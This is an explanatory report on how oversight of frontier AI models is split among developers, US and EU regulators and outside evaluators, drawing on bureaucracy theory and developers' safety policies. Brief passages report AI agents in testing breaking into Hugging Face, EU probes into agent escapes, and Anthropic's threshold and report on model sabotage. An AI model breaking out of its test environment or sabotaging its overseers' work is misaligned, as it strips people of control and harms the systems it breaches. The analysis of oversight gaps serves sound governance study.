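# Institutional interests and the division of AI oversight among developers, regulators and third parties

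## Which oversight functions are there, and who performs them for a frontier AI model?

AI oversight means finding out what AI systems can do and how their developers handle the risks, and acting on the findings. The present debate centres on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of the oversight themselves. Government agencies do some of it, as do third-party evaluators and auditors, which are part of neither the developer nor the regulator.

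Oversight consists of seven functions: setting thresholds, evaluation, monitoring, audit, approval, incident investigation and enforcement. These functions differ in the access, skill and legal power they require, and an institution can want to perform one but avoid another.

### What each function takes

Setting thresholds means deciding in advance which level of capability or risk will trigger a duty. For example, a threshold might be the point at which a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Whoever sets thresholds must know what tests can measure but does not need access to any particular model. A company can set its own thresholds, but only a law can bind a company that disagrees with a threshold.

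Evaluation is testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. It mainly requires access to the model and people who know the dangerous subject, such as hackers or biologists. Many models now work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps without a person prompting each one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed for AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gave the example of an agent that books a flight, where a test that checks only whether the booking exists can miss a serious mistake along the way. An evaluator therefore needs the full record of the agent's steps. Evaluators don't need legal power as long as the developer gives them this access.

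Monitoring means watching a model's or a developer's conduct continuously, during training or after release. It requires live logs, which contain trade secrets and customers' data, and engineers who know the system well. An outsider would need an ongoing legal right of access, which few laws grant. Developers' own monitoring can also fall short. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

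An audit is an outside check of whether a developer did what its own rules or the law require. Auditors examine the company more than the model. They read documents, question staff and compare practice with a written standard, so someone must write the standard first, and auditors need access to records the company would rather keep private.

Approval is the power to permit or stop a release. The holder can rely on tests that others ran but needs legal authority, because otherwise a company could ignore the decision. Incident investigation begins after something has gone wrong, and depends on prompt notice, preserved logs and some means of compelling answers from a firm that has reasons to withhold information. Enforcement means imposing penalties or corrections. It requires legal power and lawyers, but can be done with very little technical access if the investigators have built a good record.

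### One model, from training to release

A hypothetical company in California is training a frontier model in December 2026 and plans to sell access to it in the United States and the European Union. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge from September 2026 on internal controls and outside audits.

During training, the company does nearly all the oversight itself. It sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and monitors its own systems. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, adds a duty to disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as trusting developers to design their own risk management and publish the evidence behind it, and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

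The EU's authority over models in training is contested. Some lawyers hold that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The official was referring to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

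Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, orders several US agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, then determines whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might not take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious these problems are, because the administration finalised the voluntary framework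 in August but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

The Commerce Department has a second federal tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. It holds voluntary agreements with frontier developers, and its mandate covers biology as well as cyber, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices. CAISSI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and AP found that it has stopped publishing its research.

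The AI Act relies more on legal duties. According to Virkkunen, the developer of a very capable model must bring in external experts to test it. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, may also test a model itself under Article 92 of the Act. It must first consult the board of national representatives, and it may evaluate a model only to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for dangers that could spread across the Union. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code, and Blue Note Logic's copy of the article, *Power to conduct evaluations*, includes the fines for a developer that fails to provide it.

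Neither the US nor the EU requires an official to approve a frontier model before release. The American order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The AI Act does not require a licence for general-purpose models either, although Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release. American officials have used older law to intervene. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, Horizon reported. The Congressional Research Service describes what appears to be the same episode, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

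Suppose the released model breaks into a hospital's network. In the United States, the FBI leads the investigation of computer intrusions, and the Justice Department can prosecute anyone who uses AI to commit them. Under SB 53, the developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can sue. In the EU, the developer must report to the AI Office, which can ask questions and open proceedings, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

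In the table, "law" means that a statute or regulation backs the assignment, "voluntary" means that the developer can withdraw from it, and "nobody" means that no institution outside the developer has that function.

| Function | United States, December 2026 | European Union, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Law: the developer writes and publishes its own risk framework (SB 53). Voluntary: the NSA director applies a classified cyber threshold to models that developers submit. | Law: the AI Act defines which models carry systemic risk. Voluntary: the developer sets finer limits under the code of practice. |
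| Evaluation | Voluntary: CAISSI and the NSA test models that developers share. | Law: the developer tests, with external experts; the AI Office may test under Article 92. |
| Monitoring | Voluntary: the developer, under the Accord. Nobody in the federal government. | Law: the developer, after release. Nobody outside the developer during training, on the Commission official's reading. |
| Audit | Law: California bodies can verify disclosures. Voluntary: an auditor that the developer hires, due by 31 December. | Law: the AI Office, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints. |
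| Approval | Nobody before release. Law: export controls can cut off foreign users. | Nobody before release. Law: the Commission can restrict or recall a model later. |
| Incident investigation | Law: the FBI for computer intrusions; California receives developers' reports. | Law: the AI Office, starting from the developer's report. |
| Enforcement | Law: the Justice Department for computer crime; California's attorney general under SB 53. Nobody for the Accord. | Law: the Commission. |

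On paper, European oversight is much firmer than American oversight, but regulators have barely begun to use it. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen conceded that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, but a spokesperson said that it had so far sent only requests for information.

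The Accord's entries in the American column are commitments with deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### The functions come apart

No institution in the table performs all seven functions, and several, such as CAISSI and the FBI, appear in only one row. The institution that tests a model need not approve it, pay for the test or punish the developer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models but does not license them. In the EU, the AI Office could order an evaluation, an independent expert could run it, and the Commission could then fine the developer. Under the Accord, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor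 reports to a committee of the developer's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

Other industries group the tasks differently. AP compares AI with cars, for which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs the crash tests, analyses and publishes the data, and sets the national safety standards.

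How to combine these functions for AI is already disputed. The NSA director helps to set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this arrangement leaves nobody with the technical expertise to catch errors. She would give the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final authorisation, as they do when the government vets cloud-computing services. Liu grants that an extra assessor takes time and money, but thinks this is acceptable because the centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and staff.

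Separating oversight functions also has the drawback that an evaluator without legal power can work only with the developer's permission. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation firms, but AP notes that the companies can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations.

### Competence and interest

Some vocabulary from the study of bureaucracies helps in describing how institutions behave around these functions.

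Autonomy is an institution's freedom to do its work without interference from rivals or superiors. For example, a baker who owns her shop has more autonomy than a supermarket baker who works from head office's list.

An institution's turf is the set of tasks and subjects it treats as its own, and it may object when others take them on uninvited.

A jurisdictional claim is an open assertion that a function belongs to the claimant, as when an electrician tells a plumber, "Wiring the new boiler is my job." An institution can also disclaim a function by declaring that it does not hold it. The White House did this in the licensing passage of Executive Order 14409, where it wrote that the order gives no agency the job of approving models.

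Delegation means handing over a task while keeping responsibility for it. The AI Act allows the Commission to delegate evaluation by appointing independent experts to test a model on its behalf.

Each cell of the table has two possible explanations. The first is competence, meaning that a function goes to whoever has the access, skill and legal power to perform it. The second is interest, meaning that institutions seek functions that bring them autonomy, money or standing and avoid those that bring trouble. This report examines how much of the table each explanation accounts for.

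The NSA's place in the table could reflect either its expertise or its institutional interests. Horizon says the agency has some of the government's deepest technical cyber talent, which is a good reason to let it judge cyber capabilities. But a classified process that the agency largely controls also suits an institution that values its autonomy, and OpenAI and others have argued that the work belongs in a civilian agency. CAISI's minor role under the order is also hard to interpret. With $10 million and no permanent director, it may lack the capacity for more. But people outside the centre set that budget, and they hired and then dismissed a director within days in April 2026, so the weakness that would justify a small role results partly from decisions about how much the centre should matter.

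The problem is clearest with approval, because no government institution in either column has the power to approve a frontier model before release. One possible reason is that nobody yet knows enough about these models to say which ones are safe to release. Another is that the officials who could ask for the power fear having to answer for a bad decision at a public hearing.

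## Why do institutions claim some oversight functions and avoid others?

Economists, political scientists and sociologists have proposed several reasons why an institution might seek or refuse a task. Some think officials want money, while others point to interesting work, independence, a good reputation or safety from blame. These motives can conflict. Monitoring every frontier developer day and night would take a large staff, so an agency that wanted a bigger budget should ask for the job, but one that feared blame should avoid it because it would have to answer for anything it missed.

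### Bigger budgets

In the model that the economist William Niskanen set out in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), senior officials try to maximise their agency's budget because a bigger budget brings them status and pay. They alone know what the agency's work costs, which gives them an advantage over the legislature that funds it. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* how officials can use this advantage. They work out the largest programme that the legislature would still consider worth the price, then exaggerate the cost of anything smaller.

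A bureau may produce up to twice as much as a competitive industry would, which Conybeare's *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* gives as the upper limit of Niskanen's prediction. Suppose a legislature buys safety tests from a single agency. It values Q tests a year at 10Q − Q²/2, so each extra test is worth less than the one before, and each test costs the agency 6. If the legislature knew this cost, it would buy four tests, because any further test would be worth less than 6. It would pay 24 for something worth 32. But the agency offers eight tests for 48 and claims that a smaller programme would cost nearly as much. Eight tests are worth exactly 48 to the legislature, so it has no reason to refuse. The agency doubles its output and budget, and the legislature loses its gain of 8.

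If Niskanen is right that agencies try to maximize their budgets, an agency should claim the oversight functions that cost the most. It would prefer monitoring to setting thresholds, which a small committee can do.

The evidence for Niskanen's theory that officials maximize their budgets is weak. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (McGuire, 1981) presented the first direct tests. If the theory were right, demand for public services would look elastic, meaning that a 1% fall in their cost would lead legislatures to buy over 1% more. The theory also limits how agencies' demand for staff can respond to wages. McGuire compared both predictions with existing research on government and found support for neither.

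Dolan surveyed senior US civil servants and the public about spending on 15 government programmes (reported in Government Executive, 2002). The civil servants wanted to spend more than the public did on only two, the environment and foreign aid. Career officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted to spend less than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled. What officials say in a survey may differ from what they ask Congress for, but these officials did not favour their own programmes even when it was easy to.

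The evidence for Niskanen's theory that officials supply too much is mixed, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), which refers readers to André Blais and Stéphane Dion's 1991 summaries of two decades of tests. The theory is hard to test because researchers must first assume how closely the legislature supervises the agency. Miller and Moe objected in 1983 that Niskanen had left the legislature's own behaviour out of his model, even though the legislature and the agency produce a budget together. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy says in *The bureaucracy as an interest group* (2019) that the early theories relied on a "woefully uninformed" legislature. Some early theorists agreed with Niskanen that officials would supply too much, while others thought they would supply too little, to make their services scarce and valuable.

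Niskanen later loosened his theory. In 1975 he allowed that officials might want income and perks as well as budgets, and in 1991 he accepted that some are zealots for their agency's work. He said he had been a zealot for efficiency when he worked in government. The looser theory fits more cases but rules out less, since it could explain both an agency that asks for the power to approve AI models and one that refuses it.

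### Interesting work

In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), Dunleavy argued that senior officials care more about the status and quality of their work than about the size of their budget. They enjoy advising ministers and dislike routine management, so they reshape their organisation to keep the advisory work and pass the rest to someone else. They might do this by reorganising the department, changing its relationship with outside partners, or contracting out troublesome low-level work.

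Unlike Niskanen's original theory, this bureau-shaping theory can explain why officials might support cuts to their own department. If a ministry moves 10,000 benefits clerks into a separate agency, its budget shrinks, but its senior staff spend more of their day with ministers. In AI oversight, a ministry that behaved this way would want to set thresholds, which involves meetings with ministers and scientists, and would contract out the repetitive checking of companies' documents.

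In *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) tested Dunleavy's theory on Britain's Next Steps reforms, which from 1988 moved much of the work of government departments into separate agencies. They interviewed 77 serving and retired senior civil servants. If Dunleavy was right, these officials should have encouraged the reforms and gained more time for policy.

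The interviews contradicted both predictions. The push for the reforms came from the prime minister and Peter Kemp, the official who ran the programme with her backing. More than 80% of the interviewees thought the management role of permanent secretaries, the top officials in each department, had grown since the reforms, and none thought their policy role had. Some officials also enjoyed management. The interviewees came from only four departments and may have misremembered their motives, but they included the people Dunleavy considered best placed to reshape their departments.

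Many of them also described a public-service culture in which officials carry out a government's decision even if they dislike it. An agency with that culture might take on the job of approving AI models against its own interest if ministers insisted.

### Autonomy and reputation

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, doubted that any single quantity could explain how agencies behave. In *Bureaucracy* (1989) he argued that they usually care more about autonomy than size, and will turn down money and tasks to protect their autonomy. A review by a policy consultant who writes as davekasten repeats several of his examples, including the US armed services, which accepted smaller budgets in return for less oversight by the Pentagon. Another is the Agriculture Department, which tried to give up the food stamp program, two-thirds of its budget.

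The Social Security Administration had a similar experience with disability benefits. Its staff liked sending pensions to old people, and cheered when the offices extended their opening hours. Then Congress told them to decide who was truly disabled. This work was slow and set them against the people they served. The agency missed its deadlines, and morale collapsed.

Wilson also advised managers to protect their autonomy by looking for tasks that nobody else performs and fighting organisations that try to take over their tasks. He told them to avoid work that differs greatly from the agency's central mission or that will make enemies, and to be wary of joint ventures. A testing agency that followed these rules would look for evaluations that nobody else could do, such as tests that use classified information. It would avoid approval, which could make an enemy of every company it turned down.

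Reason's *Getting Down to Details*, a review of Wilson's book, defends the economists against him. The reviewer argues that their theories describe the relationship between governments and agencies in general, and that nobody should expect them to explain a particular agency, just as ordinary economics cannot explain each firm's share price. This defense may save Niskanen's theory as an account of government as a whole, but it makes the theory much less useful for predicting which body will claim which oversight function.

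Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the US Food and Drug Administration, argues that agencies earn autonomy through reputation, meaning what audiences such as legislators, scientists, companies and the public believe an agency can and should do. These audiences might judge whether it gets results, protects people, follows proper procedures or has expertise. An agency with a strong reputation can resist interference from politicians. Above all, it wants a reputation for something no one else offers, so a rival with the same skills threatens it even if the rival is friendly.

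Busuioc, in *Friend or Foe*, used this idea to explain why national authorities helped one EU agency and obstructed another. Europol coordinates police work on cross-border crime, and Frontex coordinates the guarding of the EU's external borders. Both depend on national authorities, which they cannot force to cooperate, and both work on subjects that governments consider sensitive. Yet border guards supplied Frontex with staff, equipment and information, while police forces withheld information from Europol. A 2008 House of Lords report estimated that up to 80% of bilateral exchanges between police liaison offices took place outside the formal systems.

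Busuioc argues that police forces earn their reputation by solving crimes at home, and that if a force shares a lead and Europol solves the case, Europol gets the credit. One interviewee said that in law enforcement the hero is "the guy who solves the case". Europol tried to win the police over by publicising its successes, but Busuioc thinks this could have made matters worse, because each success could look like a case taken from a police force. Frontex, by contrast, helped border guards do their job without replacing them. When plans emerged that would have made Frontex more of a rival, national authorities began to protect their own role against it too.

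Busuioc interviewed 21 people, and much of the evidence about police officers' motives comes from Europol staff, who had reason to complain about the police. The change in attitudes to Frontex is stronger evidence, because the agency and its field stayed the same while the threat to national authorities grew.

Busuioc also expects agencies to avoid joint work far from their main task, because it would do little for their reputation and could still reduce their control. By this reasoning, an AI testing institute would be happy to compare methods with a foreign institute, because this would improve its own tests. It would be more reluctant to share unpublished results that the other institute could announce first.

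### Blame

Reputation can also make an agency want to do less. Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, examined this in *The Blame Game* (2011). People react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, so an official may lose more from one visible failure than from several missed successes. Hood describes three ways officials protect themselves. They can manage the story, for example with excuses or well-timed announcements. They can follow rigid procedures, so that nobody can criticise their judgement. They can also pass responsibility to another organisation through delegation, partnership or privatisation.

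Marsh and colleagues' interviewees described a disagreement within Britain's Home Office over moving the Prison Service into a separate agency. Douglas Hurd, as home secretary, had no interest in the change. His successor suffered politically over the 1990 riot at Strangeways, a prison in Manchester. The next home secretary, Kenneth Baker, saw agency status as a chance to distance himself from an organisation that could ruin his career, according to a senior Home Office official. Several interviewees said the department's civil servants opposed the change because they thought of prisons as central to the Home Office and worried that they would no longer have jobs there.

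The story about Baker is one official's view of a politician's motives, so it can't prove that he acted out of fear. But it shows that people in the same institution may have opposite interests in a function. Baker stood to take the blame for prisons, while the civil servants could lose posts and influence.

Approving models exposes an institution to more blame than any other oversight function. If an agency approves a model that later helps someone attack a hospital, journalists will find its signed decision. An agency that only evaluated the model can answer that someone else decided to release it. Officials also face less blame for being too strict than for being too lenient, because few people notice the benefits they miss when a product is never released. An agency that wants to avoid blame is therefore likely to refuse the power to approve models, or to use it slowly and cautiously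 if a legislature grants it anyway.

Delegation offers only partial protection, because the regulator stays legally responsible and the public may not care who ran the failed test.

### Claims to expertise

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott describes professions such as medicine, law and accounting as competitors for jurisdiction, the recognised right to deal with a particular kind of problem. They claim this right in the courts and legislatures, before the public and in the workplace. When one profession expands, it often takes work from another, and when one neglects a problem, others take it up.

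Abbott thinks abstract knowledge is what most helps a profession compete, because it allows members to redefine a problem in their own terms. A priest will describe someone's frequent misery as a spiritual problem, a doctor as an illness and a psychologist as a pattern of thought, and each description implies that the speaker is the right person to treat it.

On Abbott's theory, a dispute over who should test an AI model begins as a dispute over what kind of problem the model is. If a model can break into computer networks, an intelligence agency can call it a weapon, a consumer regulator can call it an unsafe product, and the developer can call it a software fault that its own engineers should fix. All three descriptions may be accurate, but each makes oversight the job of a different institution.

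Abbott also noticed that competing professions often settle for a share of the work. A profession may control a task completely, supervise another that does the work, divide the task with a rival or keep only the right to advise. Nurses, for example, carry out treatments that doctors prescribe. An outside evaluator that cannot win the power to approve models might settle for advising whoever has it. The managers Wilson describes would dislike such a compromise because it leaves two institutions involved in the same work, but Abbott treats it as an ordinary outcome.

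### What companies gain and lose

Companies also weigh autonomy, reputation and blame, but they have some further reasons to keep a function or give it away.

One reason institutions claim oversight functions is to control information. A developer that does its own monitoring keeps its logs to itself and can decide what other people learn about its failures. It is therefore likely to be more willing to show outsiders a finished report than to give them access to the logs.

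Companies also care about speed. If a developer must wait three months for an outside body to approve a model, a rival may reach customers first. The developer would probably object less to outside work that runs alongside its own preparations, such as a two-week evaluation during the company's final tests. By this reasoning, outside approval is the most threatening function because it can stop the sale.

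The risk of being sued gives a company reasons both to test its models and to avoid testing them. A developer that tests thoroughly creates records that could show in court that it knew about a danger, but one that does no testing may look careless. If an outside audit finds no serious fault, the company can later cite the independent expert's finding in its defense, which gives it a reason to invite audits that it expects to pass.

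Finally, a company may regulate itself to prevent a stricter law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out this theory of pre-emptive self-regulation in 2000. People who want a law will campaign for it only if it would improve matters enough to justify the time and money. A company can reduce what the law would add by regulating itself before they organise.

Suppose that a strict law would prevent harm worth 50 to the public and that a campaign to pass it would cost 30. Campaigning is worthwhile, because the campaigners would gain 20. If companies voluntarily prevent harm worth 25, however, the law would add only 25, which is less than the campaign costs. The campaigners then do not campaign, and the companies avoid the stricter half of the rules. If a scandal reduces the cost of campaigning to 10, companies must prevent harm worth at least 40 to avoid the law.

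The theory predicts that companies will do more voluntary oversight when a law looks likely and will lose this reason for doing it when the threat passes. Everyone can benefit, because the public gets some protection without paying for a campaign and the companies face fewer restrictions. This depends on campaigners knowing how much protection the voluntary measures provide. A company that controls the information about its own safety may be able to prevent a law with measures that look stronger than they are.

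### Adding up the motives

A simple formula can bring most of these motives together. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the literature:

**Net value of a function = resources + autonomy + credit − (probability of visible failure × blame) − cost**

Resources are the money and staff that come with the function, and credit is the gain in the institution's reputation. Blame is the damage a visible failure would do to the institution, which the formula multiplies by the chance of such a failure. Cost is the money and effort needed to do the work. An institution should claim a function if its net value is positive and avoid it if the value is negative.

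The table uses invented numbers for an agency and a developer.

| Holder and function | Resources | Autonomy | Credit | Probability of visible failure | Blame | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, evaluation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Agency, approval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 20 | 2 | −4 |
| Developer, approval | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| Developer, approval after several accidents | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 30 | 1 | −2 |

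The agency's benefits from evaluation add up to 6. Subtracting an expected blame of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and a cost of 3 leaves 2, so the agency accepts evaluation. Approval also brings benefits of 6, but the expected blame is 0.4 × 20 = 8 and the cost is 2, which leaves −4. Without blame, approval would be worth 4 and evaluation 3, so blame alone makes the agency prefer evaluation.

A legislature could change the agency's decision by passing a law that protects officials who follow proper procedures. If the law halved the blame to 10, approval would be worth 0. Reducing the probability of failure from 0.4 to 0.2, perhaps by paying for better tests, would have the same effect.

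The developer initially has a strong reason to keep approval because it highly values deciding its own release dates. Once the probability of failure passes about 0.23, approval has negative value to the developer, giving it a selfish reason to ask the government to take over. But the government agency in the table would still refuse, so a series of accidents could result in neither side wanting to handle approval.

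The formula treats refusal as worth 0, which is often wrong. The public might still blame an agency after an accident if it could have asked for the power to stop dangerous models and did not. If refusal were worth −5, the agency would accept an approval role worth −4.

Ting (2002) argues in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* that we need to know how an agency would be punished for failure to predict whether it will refuse a task that gives it more chances to fail. This is a criticism of Wilson, who said that agencies avoid such tasks. Ting also doubts that extra costs explain refusals, because a well-informed legislature could pay them. He suggests that the agency may instead fear losing slack, the spare money it can spend as it likes.

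Legislatures can also give an agency a task it does not want. Ting models a legislature that can assign two tasks to one agency or split them between two. The legislature sets budgets in advance and offers rewards afterwards, such as lighter supervision. It can see whether each task succeeded but not what the agency did. If the agency wants less done than the legislature does, the legislature should give it both tasks and reserve the best reward for success on both. If the agency is too keen on one task, it may take money from the other, so the legislature does better with two agencies and two budgets.

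By this reasoning, a legislature might combine evaluation with approval if it expected a timid AI regulator, and separate them if it expected an overzealous one. A legislature that wants control can therefore divide functions among institutions even if no agency is competing for them.

### The case for competence

Competence is a simpler explanation than any of these motives. Ting calls technical fit perhaps the most obvious explanation of how governments assign tasks, with naval warfare going to the navy and retirement insurance to the agency that already handles it.

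Competence and interest often lead an institution to claim the same oversight functions. A developer is the best monitor of its own model because it has the logs and the engineers, but it also has commercial reasons to keep outsiders away. An agency with skilled testers should evaluate models because it does the job well, and it will also want to because a successful evaluation improves its reputation. Observing the functions these institutions already perform therefore cannot show whether competence or interest explains their choices.

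The predictions differ when a task suits an institution's skills but threatens its interests. Ting takes two such cases from Wilson. The US Navy neglected sealift, the transport of troops and equipment by ship, and the FBI resisted drug investigations. Both tasks were close to work the agencies already did and could have increased their budgets, so competence and budget maximising both predict that the agencies would welcome them. Wilson argues that they avoided these tasks because the work threatened their sense of mission and created new ways to fail.

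The FBI case is less clear than the Navy one. In Wilson's account, the bureau saw that it could never "solve" the drug trade as it could a kidnapping. This could reflect fear of blame or a sound judgement about what investigators can achieve. The Social Security Administration's trouble with disability claims is also ambiguous, because its staff both disliked the work and lacked experience of it. The armed services' bargain with the Pentagon is the hardest case to explain with the competence theory, because accepting less money for less supervision does not make a service better at fighting.

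Technical fit can also be hard to judge in advance. In the 1930s, American policymakers could not easily tell whether the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Trade Commission should regulate advertising for food and drugs, because one agency knew the products and the other knew commerce. Many AI questions have the same difficulty. For example, testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes knowledge of both biology and AI.

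Governments may even choose to give several agencies similar tasks so that one can catch what another misses. Ting traces this argument to Martin Landau, who defended such duplication in 1969. Having two agencies test the same model may therefore be a sensible precaution, even though it looks like the result of a turf war.

An agency's response to an offer of staff and money should be better evidence of why it claims or avoids an AI oversight function than a description of who does what today. If an agency refuses to take on the approval of AI systems because it lacks experts, it should become more willing once a legislature pays for them. If it refuses because it fears blame, new experts will help only as far as they make failure less likely, and legal protection may matter more. An agency that cares most about doing the work well should also welcome a better-qualified partner, while one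 concerned with its turf may prefer to work alone, even if it does the work less well.

Competence also changes with practice. Suppose two agencies with equal skills ask to test frontier models, and the one with more powerful allies gets the job. Five years later, the chosen agency will have experienced testers, secure computers and good relationships with developers, while the other will have none of these. The chosen agency will then be more competent, even though it got the job through influence.

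## Which oversight functions do AI developers keep, and which do they offer to others?

AI developers have had more practice at overseeing frontier models than anyone else. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar documents soon afterwards. California did not pass SB 53 until September 2025. In these frameworks, the companies make promises about safety, but they also claim jurisdiction by assigning most oversight functions to their own staff.

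### Who sets the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can substitute for the world-leading specialists, perhaps only hundreds of people, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. The last covers AI that automates research, including AI research.

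The research threshold leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgement. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and become three times as efficient at using it, a combined gain of 9 times a year. At double speed, two years of growth would fit into one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic itself decides what the normal rate is, whether progress has doubled in speed and whether AI caused it.

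In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. But it acknowledged in its policy's change log that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the work of Anthropic or the model's users.

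OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards at two levels: before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development for a model with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". All three companies wrote their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has reached one.

The law has begun to limit this freedom. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet Californian and European requirements. California's SB 53 still lets OpenAI write the detailed thresholds itself.

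This is partly because developers know better than outsiders what the tests can measure. But they do not know enough to settle the details in advance. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify which evaluations would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that companies might have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Both points support a shared standard, which no single company can provide.

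### Who tests the models and judges the tests

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found several lapses. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as keeping the best of several attempts, so the results may have understated what the model could do. The tests in one subject were not designed to leave the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned.

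Anthropic judged that these lapses all posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, and said in the new policy that it could not yet confidently predict safety margins.

The company disclosed a three-day delay, which it probably would not have done if it wanted only to protect its reputation, and its rule changes may have been sensible. But the same company ran the tests, found the faults, decided they were harmless and rewrote the rules it had broken, whereas a bank that missed a deadline for its safety checks could not give itself another three months.

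### Who decides on release

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both make final safety decisions without needing an outsider's agreement. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a corporate governance body must accept the safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before general release.

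Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also loosened their own limits because of competition. OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium risk". In April 2025 it reserved the option to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. The change divided safety experts, although several praised the company for publishing its framework at all.

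In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if those safeguards were not ready. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, called the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

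Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations alone, but promises to follow them when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. An update in April clarified that the company may still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, so pausing, which used to be a duty, is now optional.

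The company's reason was a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. If a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

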